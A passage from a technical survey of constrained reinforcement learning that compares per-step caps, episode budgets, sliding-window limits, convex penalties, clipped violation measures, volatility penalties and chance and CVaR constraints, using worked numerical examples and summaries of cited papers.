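$$D_t=\max\{c_t-M_t,\,0\},\qquad M_{t+1}=M_t+D_t,\qquad M_0=0 .$$

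If four successive steps cost 3, 1, 5 and 2, the charges are 3, 0, 2 and 0. They add up to 5, the cost of the worst step. In general,

$$\sum_t D_t=\max_t c_t .$$

The worst step's cost is now a sum of charges, which algorithms for cumulative constraints can handle. The charge for an action depends on the highest cost so far, so the agent needs $M_t$ in its state. The algorithm then maximises reward subject to $\mathbb E[\max_t c_t]\le\ell$, using small policy updates like those of Constrained Policy Optimization.

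The paper presents this limit on the expected maximum as equivalent to keeping each step's expected cost below the limit, but it is stricter. The sprint van easily meets a cap of 10 on each minute's expected cost, but it fails the same cap on the expected maximum, which is 60.

The expected maximum is still an average over episodes, though, so a van that speeds on only one shift in six, reaching 60 km/h over the limit, has an expected maximum of 10 km/h and passes. Once it has reached that speed, staying there doesn't raise the maximum, so it could drive 60 km/h over for the whole shift and still pass. Averaged over all shifts, it would gain 100 km per shift, as much as if it drove 10 km/h over all day, every day. A separate budget, like the one Zhou and colleagues combine with the running maximum, would limit this repeated speeding.

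Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, address the variation between episodes. Writing $M$ for the highest cost in an episode, they require

$$\mathbb E[M]+k\,\mathrm{Var}[M]\le \ell ,$$

where $k$ sets the degree of caution. The one-in-six van now fails by a wide margin, because the variance of its maximum is 500. A standard inequality shows that under this condition $M$ exceeds the limit with probability at most $1/(k^2\mathrm{Var}[M]+1)$. The strength of this guarantee depends on the variance. With $k=7$, the value in their experiments, it is 2% if the variance is 1 but 67% if the variance is 0.01. Their working algorithm also replaces some worst-case terms with averages and tunes others by hand, so the theorem does not strictly cover the networks they trained.

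They tested the algorithm on 19 simulated navigation tasks with seven kinds of robot. Each method trained for 6 million steps with two random seeds and a cost limit of 0. In one of the tasks, a simple robot moves across a plane to a goal among eight circular hazards, with these results after training:

| Method | Mean total cost per episode | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.622 | 2.46 |
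| Expected total cost, adjusted multiplier | 0.453 | 2.41 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.196 | 2.44 |
| Expected maximum cost | 0.092 | 2.37 |
| Mean plus variance of the maximum | 0.041 | 2.48 |

The newest method had less than half the cost of its predecessor and lost no reward. It did less well with a three-link swimming robot among eight hazards, where its cost was 0.76, compared with 0.78 without any constraint and 0.70 with an adjusted multiplier. The results also provide little evidence about bursts. When the limit is 0, a budget, a cap and a limit on expected total cost all require zero cost at every step. The experiment therefore compares how close the training methods get to zero, measured by total cost rather than by the worst step.

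It does show that a per-step method can be overcautious. In a task with a single hazard, the method that limits the expected maximum cut the mean cost to 0.002, but its reward was 1.26, compared with 2.38 without a constraint. The version with the variance term had a cost of 0.001 and a reward of 2.34, so the first method's lower reward was a failure of training and not an unavoidable result of the limit.

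Sometimes no action satisfies the limit. If the cap concerns the distance to the vehicle ahead and another driver cuts in, the van may violate it whatever it does. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* also states that an agent without prior knowledge of its environment's dynamics cannot guarantee per-step safety while it is still learning. When an update cannot meet the constraint, Zhao and colleagues' algorithm ignores reward and only tries to reduce the cost measure. This lets training continue but cannot undo earlier violations.

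### Caps that move with the unspent budget

Rewriting a hard budget as a limit on each step, equal to whatever remains unspent, doesn't by itself provide per-step protection. Wachi and colleagues prove that both forms permit exactly the same policies, so every burst the budget allowed is still possible.

The equivalence also requires limits that depend on what the agent has already spent. Suppose the agent has two steps and a hard budget of 1. It may spend the whole budget in either step, so limits fixed in advance would have to allow 1 in each. But those limits would also let it spend 2 in total. Wachi and colleagues' version for expected costs has a similar complication, because the limit at each step depends on the average past spending of the policy the agent is trying to choose.

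Discounting makes the moving limit even more permissive. Their formula divides the unspent amount by the discount factor at every step, which makes it grow. With a factor of 0.99, a budget of 10 becomes a limit of about 27 if the agent spends nothing for 100 steps.

Tomashevskiy proposes a more restrictive conversion, which divides the unspent budget by the number of steps left. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the limit for an episode of $T$ steps, numbered from 0, is

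$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t},$$

where $B$ is the budget and $C_t$ the cost so far. A filter checks each action that the trained policy proposes. If the action's estimated cost exceeds the limit, the filter substitutes a safer one. The filter also lowers the limit when traffic is dense or changes quickly.

This conversion prevents early bursts. In the ten-step example, the limit starts at 1 instead of 10, and it stays at 1 if the agent spends 1 in every step. But an agent that spends less raises its later limits. After nine idle steps, 10 units remain for one step, so the agent can spend all 10 and earn 11.0, as it would under the budget alone. The van may at first exceed the speed limit by only 0.1 km/h. If it has used none of its budget, it may exceed the speed limit by 1 km/h with an hour left and by 60 km/h in the last minute.

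The formula implies that the budget-based limit in Tomashevskiy's filter cannot fall as long as every action stays within it, because the agent uses at most an equal share of the remaining budget at each step. Only the traffic adjustment, or an action that breaks the limit, can make the filter stricter, although Tomashevskiy describes it as tightening when the budget runs down. A designer would need to add a fixed ceiling to rule out a late burst. In the ten-step example, a ceiling of 2 brings the best reward back to 10.2.

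In simulated driving, the filter reduced the average collision rate across all four tasks from 0.082 to 0.007. On the highway-merging task, the rate averaged over four levels of changing traffic fell from 0.112 to 0.012. It fell from 0.100 to 0.0005 with unchanging traffic, but only from 0.025 to 0.020 at the highest level of change, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

These are large improvements, but the experiments compared the filtered policy only with the same policy unfiltered, so they do not show whether tracking the budget works better than a fixed cap. They also do not measure how much reward is lost by using the filter. The guarantee assumes that an acceptable substitute action always exists. The policy learned to drive without the filter, so it could not learn that waiting would raise its limit. An agent trained with the filter might well learn this.

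### Limits on a sliding window

A limit on every short run of steps lies between a per-step cap and a budget for the whole episode. Hosseini, Abbasi-Yadkori and Vakili (2026), in *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints*, study rules that every block of $w$ consecutive actions must satisfy. With $w=1$ the rule is a per-step limit, and with $w$ equal to the length of the episode it can express a hard budget. For cost, a natural rule is

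$$c_{t-w+1}+\dots+c_t\le b\qquad\text{for every } t\ge w .$$

The agent can offset risky behavior with careful behavior, but only within the window. If the window is an hour long, an hour of careful driving may leave a van room for a short burst of risky driving, but a second careful hour doesn't leave room for more. The window must slide, because if the allowance were renewed at fixed times, say on the hour, the van could use up one allowance at 9:59 and the next at 10:00.

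Each of the following rules permits an average of one unit per step in the ten-step example:

| Rule | Largest possible cost in one step | Best reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in every step | 1 | 10.1 |
| At most 2 in any two consecutive steps | 2 | 10.2 |
| At most 5 in any five consecutive steps | 5 | 10.5 |
| At most 10 in all ten steps | 10 | 11.0 |

The agent earns the same reward under the two-step window and the plain cap of 2, but the cap allows a total cost of 10 over five consecutive steps, while the window allows at most 6. Under the window rule, any step with a cost of 2 must be followed by a step with no cost.

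A limit over a short window partly answers the complaint that a cap on every step forbids useful bursts. Suppose the van's excess speed, added up minute by minute, may total at most 30 km/h in any 60 minutes. It can then overtake a lorry by driving 30 km/h over the speed limit for one minute, but must obey the speed limit for the next 59. If even one minute at that speed is too dangerous, the van also needs a cap on its excess speed in each minute.

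Hosseini and colleagues prove that steady behaviour is as good as any burst under certain conditions. The reward must be the same function at every step and must not have increasing returns. The window rule must be convex and must still hold when the actions in a block rotate, with the first one moving to the end. If a block of $w$ actions satisfies the rule, then so do all its rotations. Because the rule is convex, their average also satisfies it, and this average has the same action at every step. Because the reward doesn't have increasing returns, this steady plan earns at least as much as the original block. If the number of steps is a multiple of $w$, the argument applies to the whole episode.

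Steady spending can still tie with a burst when reward is proportional to cost. The ten-step example doesn't meet the theorem's conditions because its last step gives a higher reward. Bursts can also earn more than steady spending when the length of the episode isn't a multiple of $w$. Suppose an episode has 11 steps, each unit spent earns a reward of 1, and the agent may spend at most 10 in any ten consecutive steps. Spending 1 per step earns 11. Spending 10 in the first step and 10 in the eleventh earns 20, and the limit allows this because no window contains both steps.

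Window rules also complicate learning, because an agent may be unable to switch to a better action without breaking the rule. In an extreme case, a rule requires any two consecutive actions to be identical, so the agent has to stay with its first choice even if it discovers that the other choice gives more reward. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid losses of this kind in general. Their positive results assume that the agent can move between permitted patterns in a limited number of steps. An agent that plans ahead must also remember its last $w-1$ actions. With ten possible actions and a window of five, there are 10,000 such histories.

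The method was tested on a system that assigns each incoming question to one of several language models, which differ in quality and price. The total price of any five consecutive questions could not exceed 0.40. Over 5,000 questions, the method never broke this rule and had an average reward of 0.780. A method that penalized violations with a multiplier broke it 67.6 times on average and had a reward of 0.777. But a method that ignored the rule broke it just as often, in less than 2% of windows, so obeying it could hardly have reduced the reward much.

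Their video-recommendation task is a more demanding test. Its rule limited how often each category of video could appear in a window. A method that ignored the rule had an average reward of 0.498 but committed over 4,200 violations in 5,000 rounds. The planning method had no violations and an average reward of 0.484, about 3% less. A simpler method, which picked the most promising permitted category each time without planning ahead, also had no violations and averaged slightly more, at 0.488. In both tasks, an action affects later choices only through the window rule. The van's actions also change its location and the traffic it meets, so these results do not show how much reward it would lose under a window limit.

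## Convex penalties on the size of each violation

A convex penalty allows large violations but penalizes them more than proportionally, whereas a cap treats all costs below it alike and forbids everything above it. If the cost is the excess speed and the penalty is its square, exceeding the speed limit by 20 km/h instead of 10 quadruples the penalty.

### Ten steps with a limit on squared costs

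Suppose the limit of 10 in the ten-step example applies to the sum of squared costs:

$$\max\ \sum_{t=1}^{9}x_t+1.1\,x_{10}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{10}x_t^2\le 10,\quad x_t\ge 0 .$$

Let $\lambda$ be the price of a unit of squared cost, and let $a_t$ be the reward for a unit of cost at step $t$. Each step then contributes $a_tx_t-\lambda x_t^2$, which is largest at $x_t=a_t/(2\lambda)$. The agent therefore spends in proportion to the reward rate. The tenth step pays 10% more per unit, so it gets 10% more of the cost:

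$$x_1=\dots=x_9=\sqrt{10/10.21}\approx 0.99,\qquad x_{10}\approx 1.09 .$$

This plan earns $\sqrt{102.1}\approx 10.10$, only 0.005 more than even spending. Under the linear budget, the same 10% premium made it optimal to spend all ten units in the last step.

The agent can still save up cost for a later step, but it gives up more than it gets back. If it does nothing for nine steps, it gives up nine units of cost and can raise the tenth step's cost only from 1 to $\sqrt{10}\approx3.16$, which earns a reward of 3.48.

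Other powers of the cost give the same pattern. In each row of this table, the sum of the penalties may not exceed 10:

| Penalty on each step | Cost in the tenth step | Cost in each other step | Best reward | Reward if the tenth step takes the whole allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ (linear budget) | 10 | 0 | 11.00 | 11.00 |
| $x^{1.1}$ | 2.22 | 0.86 | 10.16 | 8.92 |
| $x^{1.5}$ | 1.18 | 0.98 | 10.11 | 5.11 |
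| $x^2$ | 1.09 | 0.99 | 10.10 | 3.48 |
| $x^3$ | 1.04 | 0.99 | 10.10 | 2.37 |

Even a slightly convex penalty spreads the burst over several steps. As the power $p$ grows, the largest cost allowed in one step, $10^{1/p}$, shrinks towards 1, so the rule approaches a cap of 1 on every step.

The row for $x^2$ repeats the earlier result for square-root returns in different units. Substituting $y_t=x_t^2$ gives a linear budget on $y$ with a reward of $\sqrt{y_t}$ or $1.1\sqrt{y_t}$ at each step. In both cases, the agent spreads its use of the budget almost evenly. Diminishing returns and a convex penalty therefore discourage bursts in the same way, but the designer controls only the penalty.

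Under a convex penalty, the agent may still spend in a burst if the burst is valuable enough. If a unit in the tenth step earned 5 instead of 1.1, the agent would spend 2.71 there and 0.54 in each other step, for a reward of 18.4. Spending evenly would earn 14, and spending the whole linear budget in the tenth step would earn 50. The agent may also prefer a burst if its reward curves upwards more sharply than the penalty. With a reward of $x^3$ at every step and the same limit on squares, spending evenly earns 10 and a single burst earns 31.6.

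### Why even spending is cheapest

The general principle is Jensen's inequality. For a convex function $\varphi$ and any costs $x_1,\dots,x_n$,

$$\varphi\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n x_t\right)\ \le\ \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\varphi(x_t).$$

Multiplying both sides by $n$ makes the left-hand side the total penalty for spreading the cost evenly. No other way of dividing the same total cost has a lower penalty. For example, under a squared penalty, two steps with costs of 3 and 1 have a total penalty of 10. Moving one unit from the first to the second makes both costs 2 and lowers the total penalty to 8. The penalty falls more at the first step than it rises at the second because the curve is steeper at larger costs.

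For squares, one can write down exactly what unevenness adds. If the costs total $C$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^n x_t^2=\frac{C^2}{n}+\sum_{t=1}^n\left(x_t-\frac Cn\right)^2 .$$

The first term depends only on the total, and the second only on how far the steps differ from their average. Ten units in one of ten steps give $10+90=100$, while one unit in each step gives $10+0=10$. For a van with a total of 60 over 600 minutes, the smallest possible sum is 6, reached by driving 0.1 km/h over the limit the whole time. The steady van's sum is ten times as high, and the sprint van's is 600 times as high.

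By Jensen's inequality, dividing a given total violation evenly minimizes the total penalty, but another division may earn more reward. In the ten-step example, the agent departs slightly from an even division because the last step gives more reward.

### An ordinary CMDP with a different cost

A per-step convex penalty does not require a new kind of algorithm. In the notation used earlier,

$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\varphi(c_t)\Big]=\sum_{t,s,a}q_t(s,a)\,\varphi\big(c_t(s,a)\big).$$

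For each state and action, $\varphi(c_t(s,a))$ is a fixed number, just as $c_t(s,a)$ was. The constraint is therefore still linear in the frequencies $q_t$, and the linear programme and the single multiplier still apply. The designer only has to record $\varphi(c)$ in place of $c$. Defenders of the linear constraint recommend this remedy when they say that a dangerous minute should have a much higher cost.

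Each unit of squared cost adds the same penalty, but the marginal penalty on the original cost is $\lambda\varphi'(c)$, or $2\lambda c$ for the square. This marginal penalty rises with the size of the current violation and does not depend on earlier ones. A van's sixth sprint of the day therefore receives the same penalty as its first if the two violations are the same size.

The designer must apply the convex penalty before averaging, even within a single time step. Suppose a van drives 60 km/h over the limit for the first ten seconds of a one-minute step, then stays within the limit for the rest. Its average excess is 10 km/h, and the square of that average is 100. Squaring the excess at each moment and then averaging gives 600.

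Measurement noise causes the opposite error. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the agent observes each cost plus a random error with mean zero. These errors average out in a linear constraint, but squaring the readings adds the error's variance to the expected squared cost. If the errors in the van's speed readings had a standard deviation of 2 km/h, squaring the readings would add about 4 per minute, or 2,400 per shift, so a limit of 60 on squared cost would be meaningless without a correction.

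Squaring also loosens control over the total. A limit of 60 on the van's squared costs allows a total of about 190 if the van spreads it evenly over 600 minutes, because squaring shrinks violations smaller than 1. An owner who also wants to limit the total needs a separate linear budget, and a CMDP can include both.

Squaring the cost makes rare bursts much smaller but does not exclude them, because the constraint is still an average over episodes. With a limit of 10 on expected squared cost, an agent may incur a cost of 31.6 in a single step in one episode out of a hundred. Under a linear budget of 10, that cost could be 1,000.

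### Costs that are only ever 0 or 1

Squaring costs that are always 0 or 1, such as those in the Safety-Gymnasium running tasks, leaves them unchanged, as does raising them to any higher power. Any other convex penalty $\varphi$ that is zero at zero multiplies every violation by the same constant, $\varphi(1)$, so scaling the budget by that constant gives the original constraint.

One solution is a graded cost, such as the number of km/h above the speed threshold. A convex penalty can then distinguish a slight excess from a large one.

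To detect long runs of violations as well, the designer can apply the penalty to a window total,

$$W_t=c_{t-w+1}+\dots+c_t .$$

Suppose a robot is unsafe on 25 of the 1,000 steps in an episode, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the window covers ten steps. If the unsafe steps are far apart, each one appears in ten windows whose total is 1, so the squared window totals add up to 250. If the 25 steps are consecutive, the window total climbs from 1 to 10, stays there for 16 windows and falls back to 1. The squares then add up to 2,170, so the penalty is almost nine times as high for the same number of unsafe steps.

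As with other window rules, the agent must remember recent costs, in this case the last nine. It could instead store a single running total that shrinks by a fixed percentage at each step, but old costs would then fade gradually rather than drop out after ten steps.

### Clipping and squaring

So far every cost has been zero or positive. Often, though, the relevant quantity is the amount $g_t$ by which a step exceeds its limit, which is negative when the step leaves slack. Clipping and squaring then correct different faults in the signed sum $\sum_t g_t$:

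| Sequence | Signed sum | Clipped sum | Sum of clipped squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 violations of 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| One violation of 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| One violation of 10, then 100 steps with slack of 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 100 |

The violation in the last row shows up in the clipped sum but not in the signed sum, and only the squares distinguish the first two rows. Squaring without clipping would penalize a van driving 10 km/h below its limit as much as one driving 10 km/h above it, because the square of a negative number is positive.

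There is some disagreement about which measure is stricter. Yuan and Lamperski prefer the squares because they penalise large violations heavily. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Regret and Cumulative Constraint Violation Analysis for Online Convex Optimization*, call the clipped sum stricter. They assume that no violation can exceed some number $F$, so that

$$\sum_t [g_t]_+^2\ \le\ F\sum_t [g_t]_+ .$$

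The sum of squares is at most $F$ times the clipped sum, so it stays small whenever the clipped sum does, up to that factor. A small sum of squares does not guarantee a small clipped sum, since a million violations of 0.001 have a squared sum of only 1 but a clipped sum of 1,000. The clipped sum is therefore the stronger measure of how fast violations accumulate over a long run. The sum of squares restricts bursts more tightly, since a limit of 10 on it allows no single violation above 3.16, while the same limit on the clipped sum allows a single violation of 10.

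### Guarantees for learners that start with violations

Both papers study online convex optimisation, in which a learner picks a point in each round and only then sees the loss it causes. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed permitted point in hindsight. The learner knows the constraint in advance, but finding the nearest permitted point in every round can take too much computation. It is therefore allowed to pick points outside the permitted region, provided that the violations stay small in the long run.

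Yuan and Lamperski make each round's multiplier proportional to the current clipped violation, $[g]_+$. The gradient of $\tfrac12[g]_+^2$ is $[g]_+$ times the gradient of $g$, so the learner is in effect doing gradient descent on the loss plus a squared penalty. Over $T$ rounds, the regret and the sum of squared clipped violations each grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt T$, and the sum of clipped violations grows at most in proportion to $T^{3/4}$.

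For bursts, the most relevant result is a bound on each individual violation that shrinks like $T^{-1/6}$, which is 0.1 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. The bound on the squares does not imply this, because it alone would allow one violation of about $T^{1/4}$, or 32 over the same million rounds. The proof requires a smooth constraint, a long enough run and a starting point that already nearly satisfies the limit.

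In a two-dimensional test with random losses, an older algorithm swung widely across the boundary of the permitted region. The signed sum of its violations was very small but the clipped sum was very high, so the cancellation happened in practice and was not just a possibility left open by the proof. The new algorithm stayed close to the boundary. In a second test, which scheduled three power generators under an emissions limit, it kept violations much smaller than earlier methods did, and its cost was close to that of the best fixed schedule. In a third test, on matrix approximation, its clipped violation was higher than that of one older method but soon levelled off.

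Yi and colleagues lowered the bound on the clipped sum to $T^{1/4}$ while keeping regret at $\sqrt T$. For a million rounds, the bound falls from on the order of 32,000 to on the order of 32. When the losses are strongly convex, both regret and clipped violation grow only like $\log T$. Their algorithm adds up past clipped violations to set how strongly it penalises the next one. Clipped violations are never negative, so satisfying the constraint in one round cannot reduce the penalty on a later violation.

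Clipping makes some proofs harder. Many assume Slater's condition, which requires some choice that satisfies the constraints with strict slack. No choice can do this for a clipped violation, because it is never below zero, and this prevented Yuan and Lamperski from adapting one existing algorithm. *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) drops the assumption. When an adversary chooses the constraints, its basic method bounds only the sum of signed violations, but a variant that uses clipped violations to update the multiplier also bounds the clipped sum.

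Learning is harder if the constraint changes every round and the learner sees it only after acting. Researchers widely believed that in two or more dimensions, a learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ could not guarantee a clipped sum below that order. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, disproved this in two dimensions by reducing the bound on the clipped sum to order $T^{1/3}$.

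After each round, the learner moves to the nearest point that satisfies every constraint seen so far. If that point violates the next constraint, the new constraint cuts away part of the region that satisfied the earlier ones. The proof shows that a constraint causing a large violation must remove a substantial amount of the region's area or perimeter. Both are finite at the start, so the violations cannot add up too quickly. The argument requires at least one point that satisfies all the constraints, including future ones.

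### Learners that swing around the budget

In a CMDP, unlike in any of these problems, the learner's choice in one round changes its situation in the next. Violations can also cancel across training episodes as the learner alternates between going over its budget and staying under it.

In the ten-step example, spending under the linear budget jumps as the multiplier passes 1 or 1.1. A learner that adjusts the multiplier in small steps can cross these values repeatedly, causing such swings. With squared costs, each step's spending is $a_t/(2\lambda)$, so raising the multiplier by 1% lowers spending by about 1%. This removes the jumps if the agent can vary its cost continuously, but they can remain if it has only a few actions to choose from.

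Zuo and colleagues smooth the learning problem by rewarding the policy for keeping some randomness, which prevents extreme changes, and by adding a squared term that keeps the multiplier from swinging. They also tighten the limit by a safety margin, which is wide at first and narrows as the agent learns. The clipped sum then stays constant as training continues, apart from logarithmic factors. Earlier methods of this kind with guarantees for the latest policy had bounds of order $T^{6/7}$ or more, where $T$ is now the number of episodes.

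Their guarantee on reward is weaker, with a bound on regret that grows like $T^{5/6}$, compared with $\sqrt T$ for some methods whose guarantees cover only an average of the policies. For a million episodes, these bounds are 100,000 and 1,000 before constants. But an average can hide oscillation, because a policy that overspends and one that underspends may meet the budget when mixed. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that most guarantees for methods that adjust a multiplier apply to averages, mixtures or signed sums, and not to the final policy that someone would deploy.

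Yu and colleagues go further and require that, with high probability, every training episode uses a policy whose expected cost is within budget. Their algorithm overestimates costs to allow for uncertainty about the environment. It must start with a policy known to be safe, and its bound on regret is inversely proportional to that policy's slack. If the budget is 25, a starting policy with an expected cost of 24 gives a bound five times as high as one with an expected cost of 20.

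These CMDP guarantees clip each episode's expected total, so they can still miss a burst within an episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, clip at every step instead:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[c(s_h^k)-\tau\big]_+ .$$

Here $s_h^k$ is the state at step $h$ of episode $k$, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable cost. Low costs at some steps can no longer make up for a high cost at another. The algorithm works backwards from states whose cost exceeds $\tau$ and marks any state from which every action might lead to one of them. For example, it would mark the state of a van that is too close to a junction to stop, even if the van has not yet broken a rule.

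The algorithm's total violation grows like the square root of the number of steps, and the paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If every unsafe state exceeds $\tau$ by at least some fixed amount, the total does not grow with the length of training, apart from logarithmic factors. The agent cannot avoid violations altogether because it begins without knowing which actions are safe. Because this measure clips violations without squaring them, one violation of 0.5 counts the same as fifty violations of 0.01.

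### Penalising uneven rewards

Financial researchers have developed a related penalty for rewards. A bank that checks its traders' results every day cares about the swings during the year as well as the final profit. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, measure these swings by the variance of the reward at individual steps,

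$$\nu_\pi^2=\mathbb E\big[(r-J_\pi)^2\big],$$

where the expectation weights each state and action by how often policy $\pi$ visits it, and $J_\pi$ is the average reward per step. The agent maximises $J_\pi-\kappa\nu_\pi^2$, with $\kappa$ setting its aversion to volatility.

Their example has two routes and no randomness. One route has small gains and losses that cancel out. The other includes a loss of 10, which a later gain offsets. Both totals are 0, so the variance of the total is 0 for each route and cannot distinguish them, but the reward volatility of the second route is a hundred times that of the first.

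If the second route gives even a tiny bonus, an agent that considers only the mean and variance of the total will choose it. The linear budget is just as sensitive to such a bonus.

Low volatility guarantees a fairly steady total, since Bisi and colleagues prove that the variance of the discounted total is at most $\nu_\pi^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. The reverse doesn't hold. For example, a share price can swing all day and still close where it opened.

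Volatility alone would be a poor safety limit on costs, however, because a van that drives 50 km/h too fast all day has zero volatility. The average squared cost equals the square of the average cost plus the variance, so it penalises both a high average and variation around it.

Volatility also complicates training, because the penalty at each step depends on the policy's own average, which changes as the policy improves. Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021), in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore alternate between two tasks. They first measure the current average $y$. They then hold it fixed and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward

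$$r-\kappa r^2+2\kappa y r .$$

The objective never decreases from one round to the next, and any standard algorithm can do the second task. When $1+2\kappa y$ is positive, dividing by it gives $r-\kappa' r^2$, with $\kappa'=\kappa/(1+2\kappa y)$. So a preference for low volatility amounts to reshaping the reward at each step, much as squaring reshapes the cost.

Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, argue that a preference for even rewards can lead an agent to the wrong strategy. In their example, a trader must sell a million shares within five days. Selling everything on the first day lowers the price and causes a known loss, while selling slowly exposes the trader to price changes. A very cautious trader should sell everything on the first day, but an agent trained to reduce ordinary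 volatility never did, because a large loss on one day makes the daily results uneven.

The new measure uses each reward's deviation from the expected reward at that step, instead of from a common average. With this measure, the most cautious agents sold everything on the first day. In a simpler two-step example, the two rewards always add up to 1. The agent chooses a number $a$, and the first reward has mean $a$ and standard deviation $|a|$. Ordinary volatility is lowest at $a=1/4$, a compromise between predictable and equal rewards. The new measure is lowest at $a=0$, where the rewards are exactly 0 and 1.

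This may be right for a trader, but it removes the protection against planned bursts. An agent that spends all ten units in the tenth step of every episode never departs from its own schedule, so the new measure of its costs is zero. Unlike ordinary volatility, the new measure cannot be reduced to one fixed reshaping of the reward. One method is to search over the targets and solve an ordinary reinforcement learning problem for each set of targets.

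A variance penalty applies to unexpectedly good outcomes as well as bad ones, so Cacciamani and colleagues also propose penalties that penalise large gains less. In another of their experiments, an agent crosses a grid where each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 35, and entering a forbidden square gives −35 and ends the episode. The agents most averse to uncertainty headed straight for a forbidden square, because a quick loss was predictable.

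### Convex functions of average behaviour

The penalties above apply a convex function to individual steps. Convex reinforcement learning usually applies one to average behaviour instead, which can give a different result. *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints* uses convex sets, which can express requirements that an ordinary budget cannot, such as having a robot visit all parts of a grid about equally often.

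A convex constraint on expected total costs does not depend on when those costs occur. If total cost is the only measurement, requiring $(\mathbb E[C])^2\le100$ is the same as requiring $\mathbb E[C]\le10$, and the agent can still incur all ten units in one step. With several measurements, a convex set can restrict combinations of totals, but the totals still don't show when the costs occurred.

The method also returns a mixture of policies, and the agent draws one at random before each episode. Only the mixture's average needs to lie in the set. Individual policies may lie well outside it, so here too, underspending by some policies can offset overspending by others.

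A designer could treat each minute's cost as a separate measurement and limit $\sum_t(\mathbb E[c_t])^2$. This has the same weakness as a cap on each minute's expected cost. The sum is 3,600 for a van that sprints at the same minute every day, but only 6 for one that picks the minute at random. Squaring each cost before averaging gives 3,600 for both.

Mutti and colleagues examine what this order of operations means for someone who will run a policy only a few times. Suppose the owner's penalty is the square of the fraction of minutes that the van spends speeding. The bad-day van speeds for a tenth of its minutes on average, and the square of that average is 0.01. But on any given shift it speeds either the whole time, with probability one tenth, or not at all, so the expected penalty is 0.1, ten times the figure calculated from average behaviour.

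They bound how much an agent can lose by optimising for average behaviour when only $n$ episodes will take place. The bound shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many episodes. It is weakest when there is only one episode, as for a robot that trains in simulation and then performs once in the real world. Small simulations confirmed that the loss can be substantial. In one, the agent had six steps in which to visit a few states as equally as possible. The policy designed for a single episode always succeeded because it took account of where the agent had already been. The policy designed for the average chose at random and sometimes visited the states unevenly.

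A convex penalty on each step's cost avoids this loss, as a linear constraint does. Replacing $c$ with $\varphi(c)$ leaves the total linear in how often the agent visits each state and action, so its expected value in a single episode equals its value at the average visit frequencies.

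## Limiting the worst episodes with chance and CVaR constraints

A convex penalty on each step's cost discourages bursts, but because the penalty is averaged over episodes, an occasional episode can still be very bad. Chance and CVaR constraints limit those bad episodes directly. Chow and colleagues recommend them where unlikely events have serious consequences. In one of their experiments, an agent chooses which advertisements to show, and the company wants revenue to reach a yearly target even when things go badly.

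Later papers also argue that a limit on average cost can allow rare, very costly episodes. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) gives an example in which only 5% of episodes have any cost, so each of those could cost 500 without exceeding an expected budget of 25. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) adds that an optimal agent may mix rare catastrophic behaviour with frequent, overly cautious behaviour to bring its average cost down to the limit.

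The argument assumes that a good episode can't make up for a bad one. That is true if someone gets hurt or a robot breaks. It is less clear for a company that owns a thousand vans and pays a small fine for every km/h over the limit, because the yearly bill depends only on the average.

### Value at risk and CVaR

Take again the policy that costs 0 in 90 out of 100 episodes and 100 in the other 10, for a mean of 10.

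The value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)$, is the smallest number that the episode's total cost exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(C)=\min\{z:\Pr(C>z)\le\alpha\}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the value at risk of this policy is 0, because only 10% of episodes have a cost above 0. With $\alpha=0.09$, it is 100. The chance constraint $\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$ is equivalent to $\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C)\le d$.

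CVaR is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. The worst tenth here consists of the ten episodes that cost 100, so the CVaR is 100. With $\alpha=0.2$, the worst fifth also includes ten episodes that cost nothing, and the CVaR is 50.

The next table compares this policy with three others, for a budget of 25 and a worst fraction of one tenth.

| Costs in 100 episodes | Mean | Share above 25 | VaR | CVaR |
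|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 episodes at 10 | 10 | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 90 at 0, 10 at 100 | 10 | 10% | 0 | 100 |
| 90 at 0, 10 at 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 99 at 0, 1 at 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0 | 100 |

All four policies satisfy a chance constraint with a tolerance of 10%, but only the first satisfies a CVaR limit of 25. The third policy's cost in every bad episode is ten times the second's, yet the two have the same violation probability and value at risk. The third policy would violate even the ordinary limit on the mean, so a chance constraint isn't simply a stricter version of the expected budget.

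CVaR has a milder form of the same weakness. It averages over the worst tenth of episodes, so one episode with a cost of 1,000 counts as much as ten with a cost of 100. If all other episodes have zero cost, a CVaR limit of 25 allows one episode in a hundred to have a cost of 250, while an expected budget of 25 allows 2,500. For events rarer than $\alpha$, the CVaR limit is tighter by a factor of $1/\alpha$, but the permitted cost still grows as the event becomes rarer.

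### When an agent is already over budget

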